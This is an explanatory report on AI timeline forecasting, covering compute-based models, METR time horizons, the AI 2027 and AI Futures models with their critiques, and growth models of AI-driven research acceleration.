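Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. Doubling cumulative research effort yields about 1.25 doublings in software efficiency and five in computation per dollar. Davidson expects investment to speed up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, as companies and governments "wake up" to its value.

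If AI automates half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the output. How much further it rises depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, getting from 20% to 100% automation takes 5 years if automation speeds up research in this way and 14 years if it doesn't.

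Feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the compute requirement. Davidson found that raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP delayed AI by 19 years in Cotra's model (from 2043 to 2062) but by only 12 in his own (from 2038 to 2050). This is partly because he also assumed a wider gap for the higher requirement. For a given endpoint, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful at a lower level of compute and has longer to accelerate research, so the transition is slower but ends earlier.

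In 2025, John Crox changed two of the model's assumptions. He raised the annual growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about twelvefold, in line with Epoch AI's measurements. He also lowered the estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that AI systems of late 2024, with an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

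| Year of full automation | Original growth rates | New growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 | late 2028 |

On their own, the new growth rates bring the date forward by more than five years and the lower requirement by eight. Together they bring it forward by a little over eleven years rather than thirteen, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. Once the requirement is lowered, the new growth rates save only about three years. How many of the eleven years are due to each change therefore depends on which is applied first.

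The simple timeline formula shows the same thing more clearly. Going from 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ FLOP takes 22.6 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. Twelvefold growth alone saves 14.3 years, and the lower requirement alone saves 9.3. These savings can't be added, because their total of 23.6 years is longer than the original wait. Making both changes reduces the wait to 4.9 years.

Growth rates matter more than the requirement in this calculation, but less in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Feedback from automation probably explains much of this difference, because it speeds up the final stage of progress even when initial growth is slow. Davidson's model also caps the share of the world's chips that a single training run can use.

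Crox's growth rates have better support than the 2.5% figure, which is a judgement based on coding and research benchmarks and interviews with AI researchers. Crox gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. Assuming low automation, a wider gap and slower growth delayed full automation to about 2036, while the opposite assumptions brought it forward to the end of 2026. The 2026 scenario has failed, since AI is far from performing every task in the economy.

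Davidson also published a parameter-importance analysis. He moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the seven with the most effect:

1. the compute requirement for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much research slows when more people work in parallel
4. how much software improves with more research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
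6. how strongly the remaining human tasks limit research
7. how far AIs can make up for less training by thinking for longer

This list ranks effects on takeoff speed (the time from 20% to 100% automation), not on the arrival date. The two can move in opposite directions, as the effective FLOP gap shows. The ranking also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave each parameter. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a note by the group that programmed the model, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis". So the absence of spending growth from the list is not evidence that it has little effect on the date.

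In Davidson's model, lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date from 2043 to 2034. He also followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, although most measurements suggested one to two years. He wrote that assuming faster doubling would bring the date forward by two to five years.

### What went wrong in 2020

That cautious assumption turned out to be the main error in both models. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to later Epoch AI estimates cited by Astral Codex Ten. The 3.6 figure is higher than the 2.5 in Crox's comparison, presumably because it covers the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast.

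The later estimate combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 1.3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which leaves about 2.8-fold growth for physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption about algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error.

The two-parameter formula shows what this does to the date. Starting in 2020 with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude:

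| Growth rates | Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 0.67 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 0.92 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 30 years, which gives her median of 2050. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the formula's date within about a year of the fully corrected one, with no change to the anchors that critics found strange.

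Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise for that goal directly and might have to solve several separate problems. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years.

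This adjustment was only part of the mistake, because halving every 16 months corresponds to 1.7-fold progress a year, still far below threefold. Astral Codex Ten explains the gap by arguing that measured progress varies by as much as a factor of ten between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy target with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

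Cotra's way of handling uncertainty made the problem harder to see, because she used a broad distribution for the compute requirement but single values for growth in each forecast. In a critique that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as "static singular values" instead of distributions that change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

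If Cotra had used distributions, her result would have reflected the uncertainty about algorithms. Suppose she had given equal chances to 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and threefold progress. With her expected growth in physical compute, the formula gives waits of about 22, 18 and 13 years, so a third of the probability falls on a date around 2033. A formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as a parameter worth more research.

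But Cotra would also have needed a wide enough distribution. The studies she consulted gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, so a distribution fitted to them could easily have excluded the later estimate of threefold yearly progress, which means halving every seven and a half months. Hobbhahn, who also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, had two more years of data.

### Is the new figure any firmer?

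Threefold progress a year is a better estimate than 1.3-fold, but it isn't settled. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is tenfold, with a wide margin of error. The increase from threefold to tenfold is larger than the one from 1.3-fold to threefold, although part of it comes from also counting better training data.

A yearly rate may not be the right way to describe algorithmic progress. When Hans Gundlach and co-authors ran experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.42.

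If this pattern continued while training compute grew fivefold a year, the measured advantage would nearly double every year (5^0.42 ≈ 2), even with no new inventions. The calculation extrapolates from two small experiments across ten orders of magnitude, so the doubling is only illustrative. It also covers just one design change, and other improvements may help equally at every scale.

Still, scale dependence would matter for forecasts of a slowdown. To model a stall in chip spending, an analyst would normally lower the growth of physical compute and leave algorithmic progress unchanged. If part of that progress comes from running the same algorithms at larger scale, that part would slow too, and the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

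## How much does the shape of the curve decide forecasts from task length?

Since 2025, several forecasters have begun extrapolating a measured trend instead of inferring a compute requirement from brains or scaling laws. The trend is usually the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR calls the time horizon. Their dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes the same time or is quicker than the last. With the inputs of one prominent forecast, making each doubling 10% quicker than the last cuts the wait from about six years to three.

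### What a time horizon measures

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve that falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

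chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, but an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

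METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a score that a computer can check, which is rarely true of work in a real job. The human times also reflect how long the tasks take people without prior context, such as new hires. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A forecaster therefore has to judge how long the horizon on these tasks must be before AI can take over the coding at a real company.

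### From a horizon to a date

A forecast needs the current horizon H₀, the current doubling time T₀, the shape of the curve, and the threshold that counts as full coding automation. On an exponential curve, where every doubling takes equally long,

months to arrival = T₀ × log₂(threshold ÷ H₀)

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a supporting model, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, while Lifland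 assumed ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones.

Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months on the exponential curve. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours and takes ten doublings, or 45 months.

The model used the exponential in about 45% of its simulations and a superexponential curve in another 45%. On the superexponential, each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, with a set at 0.1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If r stands for 1 − a, the time for n doublings is a geometric series:

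T₀ + T₀r + T₀r² + … + T₀rⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × (1 − rⁿ) / a

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/a. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which is 45 months with these inputs. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/a. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects that date.

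| Time saved on each doubling (a) | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 0.05 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference puts their dates 28 months apart on the exponential, but less than eight months apart on the superexponential with a = 0.1. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less to forecasters who accept that superexponential. Those who reject it have to defend a threshold that nobody knows how to measure.

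### The critique of AI 2027

Critics noticed early that the superexponential curve's forecasts depend little on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user cut that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. By the formula, the 36 extra doublings delay a ten-year horizon by over 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential.

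titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the simulations drew most inputs at random but fixed a at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every run. The table shows why the first omission mattered. Moving a from 0.05 to 0.15 brings the ten-year horizon forward by almost two years. Even the scenario's own publicity was inconsistent about it, because a graph of the trend had a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier.

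titotal, a computational physicist, then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters, both grew faster than an exponential, and both fitted about equally well. One was the AI 2027 formula with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a at 8.4%, and it reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other was a formula of titotal's own, and it gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Jurkovic's threshold lies below both forecasts for 2030. Lifland's lies below only one of them, so on his threshold the choice between two equally good fits decides whether the superhuman coder arrives by 2030 at all.

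Another test ran the model backwards from 2025 and compared the result with history. The superexponential curve matched past horizons poorly. The model's factor for how much AI was speeding up research also fell to about 0.6 by the time the run reached 2022, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

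The model first estimated how much progress at the 2024 pace of research it would take to reach a superhuman coder, then let AI speed up that pace. As a result, even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. The superexponential version also made each doubling of task length easier than the last, which accelerated growth further.

### The reply

The AI 2027 modellers replied in late 2025. They paid titotal $500 for finding errors, agreed that one can draw many different curves through the data, and defended the superexponential.

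The poor backcast came largely from a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, on Lifland's median, 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate between the gains over research without AI, 0.1 and 7.5. Their geometric mean is 0.87, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06, so research in the model accelerated too early.

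Fixing this delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, while the exponential matched them worse. The modellers attributed the good match to luck, since they had not checked the curves against past horizons before publishing.

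They also defended the fact that, for a given doubling time, the curve reaches an infinite horizon on the same date wherever it starts. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, then an AI with a shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. Starting at one minute instead of 15 means going back 3.9 doublings, to a point where a doubling takes 6.8 months, so the infinite horizon is 68 months away instead of 45. This answers the nanosecond example, which changed the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the measured doubling time, since an error in today's horizon alone hardly changes it.

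Their main argument for superexponential growth defines a task's length as the time a person needs to do it. A superintelligent AI would beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Forecasters who think of length as a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, find this less persuasive because there will always be harder tasks.

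A second argument is that later doublings should be easier because they rely on a few closely related skills, and progress on related skills should be more sudden than progress on unrelated ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take planning, breaking problems into parts and noticing mistakes, which are used over and over in any long project. titotal had doubted that the argument holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

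Neither argument gives a value for a, or even shows that the acceleration has begun. The modellers conceded that growth could stay close to exponential until AI was nearly superintelligent, though they thought this unlikely. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration starts with tasks lasting weeks to months. He estimated how hard different doublings would be relative to each other, without looking at what the estimates implied, and they suggested that the AI 2027 curve accelerated too much at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple, but lowered the median of a to 0.08 for the next model. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, that small change alone delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite by 11 months.

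### What the measurements show about the shape

METR fits an exponential, which it found fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The simplest hyperbola is the superexponential formula with a set to 0.5, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. If METR tested that kind, its result counts against a far steeper curve than the one in AI 2027. A mild superexponential fits about as well as other curves, as titotal's exercise shows. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed and small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings.

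Some doublings of task length may add less difficulty for an AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere each doubling added nearly the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AIs improved steadily, their time horizons would grow faster across the easy range and then return to exponential growth. So a burst of fast doublings may not be the start of superexponential growth, though the analysis doesn't show what happens at horizons of months.

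The doubling time also depends on the years and tasks included. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

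The table below applies METR's doubling times to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, which METR re-estimated at 320 minutes. The waits are measured from the model's release in late 2025, assuming exponential growth.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Years to 250 hours | Years to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.4 | 2.9 |

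If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one is 10% quicker than the one before, the forecast falls from 4.3 years to 2.6. An exponential fitted only to the period since 2024 gives a similar 2.9 years. The recent speedup can therefore support either a superexponential or a faster exponential, and the choice makes little difference to the forecast for this threshold.

Whether the speedup lasts matters more. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives his reasons for doubting that the speedup was evidence for one. Other benchmarks had sped up too, though nobody expects them to grow superexponentially. Companies had also begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they could not keep increasing it at the same rate once it made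 up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown for the same reason, but notes that the current rate suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people appear to matter less than the choice of curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long each task takes. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short, and the doubling time would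 be wrong as well.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The time horizon now has one job, which is to set how much effective compute this milestone requires:

1. Convert the past trend in time horizon from calendar time into effective compute.
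2. Extend the trend, with each doubling needing a little less extra effective compute than the last, until it reaches the threshold horizon.
3. Take the effective compute at that point as the requirement for an automated coder.
4. Fit a schedule for how much coding AI automates along the way, using an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers.

A less steep curve therefore raises the requirement. It also stretches out the schedule, which reduces the help that AI gives researchers on the way to meeting that requirement.

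With Lifland's median parameters, the superexponential version of the old model predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year | Data and parameters |
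| Less speedup from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years | Mostly structure, partly the bug |
| Slower growth in a leading company's compute and staff | 1 year | Parameters |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year | Structure |

The two-year item includes a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The new model makes each successive improvement harder to find, so the effect of a one-off speedup in research fades.

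None of the five years came from giving up the superexponential. Kokotajlo's switch to an exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, as much as everything on that list did for Lifland. The same switch mattered much less in the old model. With Lifland's median parameters, it moved the forecast back 20 months, to September 2028. This is probably because AI sped up research so much in the old model that the last doublings passed quickly on either curve. Weakening the feedback from automation corrected one doubtful assumption but made the forecast more sensitive to the shape of the curve, which is also doubtful.

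The AI Futures Model's builders ran a basic sensitivity analysis and found that some parameters matter much more than others. They gave the five most influential ones the main sliders on the model's website. Thomas Kwa built a simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model was so sensitive to how much easier each doubling of task length becomes.

Kwa's model, in the February 2026 note from METR, shows what happens to the forecast without any horizon curve. It links the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, directly to effective compute, E:

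ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(E / E₅₀)

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with capability. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the left side of the equation from 0 to 4.6. Over Kwa's range for 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2, this requires effective compute to grow between about a thousandfold and about 240-millionfold. At Kwa's growth rates for early 2026 (2.6-fold a year for compute and fivefold for software), that takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

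In the full model, automation speeds up software research and compute growth later slows. The median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. Kwa deliberately ruled out superexponential growth in capability unless the inputs grow that fast, and assumed that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Most simulations still reach 99% before 2036, and Kwa thought a later date would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. A forecast for the early 2030s therefore doesn't require a superexponential time horizon. It still requires a guess about v, which describes how capability turns into automation and is no easier to measure than a.

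### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In the first check on AI 2027, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and used no new model. In February, they found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Stretching the scenario this way keeps its acceleration, so the method tests the speed of the forecast more than its shape.

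In April, new data and parameters led Kokotajlo and Lifland to forecast the automated coder earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. They added METR's new task suite and results for three newer models. They also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

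The shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. In the simple formulas, the wait is proportional to the doubling time T₀ on both curves, so reducing T₀ from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 27%, or about a year of the nearly four that Kokotajlo had expected. Cutting the threshold to a third saves 1.6 doublings, which is about six months on an exponential and less on a superexponential.

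In August, the AI Futures Project restructured its model to set the requirement for an automated coder using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as well as the time horizon. Its forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight. They said they relied less on the time horizon because nobody knew which value corresponded to full coding automation, and because people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon's growth was superexponential. The dates became only slightly earlier. For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave nearly the same answer, although he had chosen the inputs to all of them himself.

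The shape of the curve matters less in forecasts based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers), because fewer doublings remain. Kokotajlo's inputs require only 4.2 doublings, so making each one 10% quicker than the last cuts the wait from 21 months to 18. The same speedup saves three years over the 16.3 doublings from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks. But forecasts based on uplift depend on how large it is today, which is also disputed.

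The year's largest change came in November, in response to new data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the AI Futures forecasters derived the 1.7-fold speedup that they had considered unlikely in August.

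Lifland and colleagues left the model's equations and parameter distributions unchanged, but kept only the simulated runs that showed a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers, a harder milestone than the automated coder, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median date was later, because the added requirement implied slower growth than most of those runs had.

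The forecasters also used two extrapolations besides this filtered model. A straight-line extrapolation of how good AIs are at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of employees' estimates of how much AI raised their productivity gave mid-2028. Neither accounts for AI further speeding up its own progress. The different shapes and measures gave dates less than a year and a half apart because all of them had only a short distance left to extrapolate.

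The starting point is now the weaker part of the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If AI's 80% share applies on a logarithmic scale, a doubled pace implies an AI speedup of 1.7, which is the forecasters' figure. On the same assumption, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace implies AI speedups of 1.2 to 2.4. A true speedup near 1.2 would fit the original model much better, and most of the reason for moving the dates would disappear.

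### Which tasks count

Horizons rose faster in 2026 than some of METR's staff expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by one of them, reports a median guess of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Early in the year, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and METR had estimated the rest.

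A horizon can also become very long without AI taking over research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. AIs could therefore reach Lifland's ten-year threshold on such tasks without having the abilities it is supposed to indicate. This weakens the claim that a superexponential makes the choice of threshold unimportant, because the curve can bring different thresholds closer together in time only if the horizon measures the right kind of work.

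In November, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but work that required judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters do not yet have a long series of measurements for this kind of work to fit a curve to, whatever its shape.

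## When do growth assumptions produce an explosion, and when a modest gain?

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons or coding uplift assume that AI speeds up its own development, at least until AI reaches the milestone they are forecasting. Economists use growth models to work out whether that acceleration would continue by itself and how it would affect the wider economy. Their results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to infinite income before 2060. Two assumptions account for most of the difference: how much progress extra research effort produces, and how easily AI labour can replace inputs that don't grow with it.

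### Returns to research effort

Modellers use r for the returns to research effort, measured as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input doubles too. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the extra input then produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if r is below 1.

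Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation for this process:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. φ is below 1 if percentage improvements get harder to find as software improves. λ is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. In these terms, r = λ/(1 − φ). When R grows in proportion to A, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

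The table applies this with λ at 1, so that effort enters one for one. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold gain.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 16 months |

At r = 1.3, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then, but we can't use it to predict when. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, progress at r = 1.3 accelerates much more gently, and each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the last.

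### What is r?

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if progress has been steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which puts r at the boundary value of 1.

Other estimates are slightly higher. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used 1.25. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. Epoch AI researchers surveyed the methods in 2024 and, according to Whitfill and Wu, found that a value above 1 was possible but the evidence was mixed.

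These differences are small compared with the disagreement over how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list five estimates, and the table shows the r that each implies if effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 3.3 |
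| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Initial training, single overall rate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.70 |

The top and bottom rows probably both give misleading estimates of r. Companies do their important research at large scale, which counts against the 1.5-fold figure. The tenfold figure includes gains from better training data, but the measure of effort leaves out what companies spend on data. Without those two rows, the estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1.

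Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6. Effort may also have started growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

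### Is the loop already strong enough?

The test of whether r exceeds 1 applies to a future in which AI does all the research. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better model would have to help researchers for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to increase it by about 15%.

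The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold boost, which works out to a compounded 9% per point. The fourfold figure is also very likely an overestimate, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

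Their conclusion depends on r. If r is 2.1, as the tenfold estimate implies, the threshold falls to 7% per point and the engineers' figure exceeds it. A twofold boost, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, gives 4% per point, which is below the threshold for either value of r. The evidence therefore leans against a self-sustaining loop, but generous readings of both r and the boost would reverse that conclusion.

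Even a self-sustaining loop might not last long. AI could become very good at optimising some algorithms and contribute little to others. If two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, probably in work that is easy to check. Faster progress in these narrow skills might not carry over to the abilities that matter to most of the economy.

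### The elasticity of substitution

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and the r > 1 test ignores what happens when that runs short. Economists represent this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

output = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is AI labour, K is everything else, s is the weight on K, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^s × L^(1−s). Suppose both weights are one half, both inputs start at 1, and AI labour rises a millionfold while K stays fixed.

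| σ | Rise in output | Limit with infinite AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 88-fold | 512-fold |
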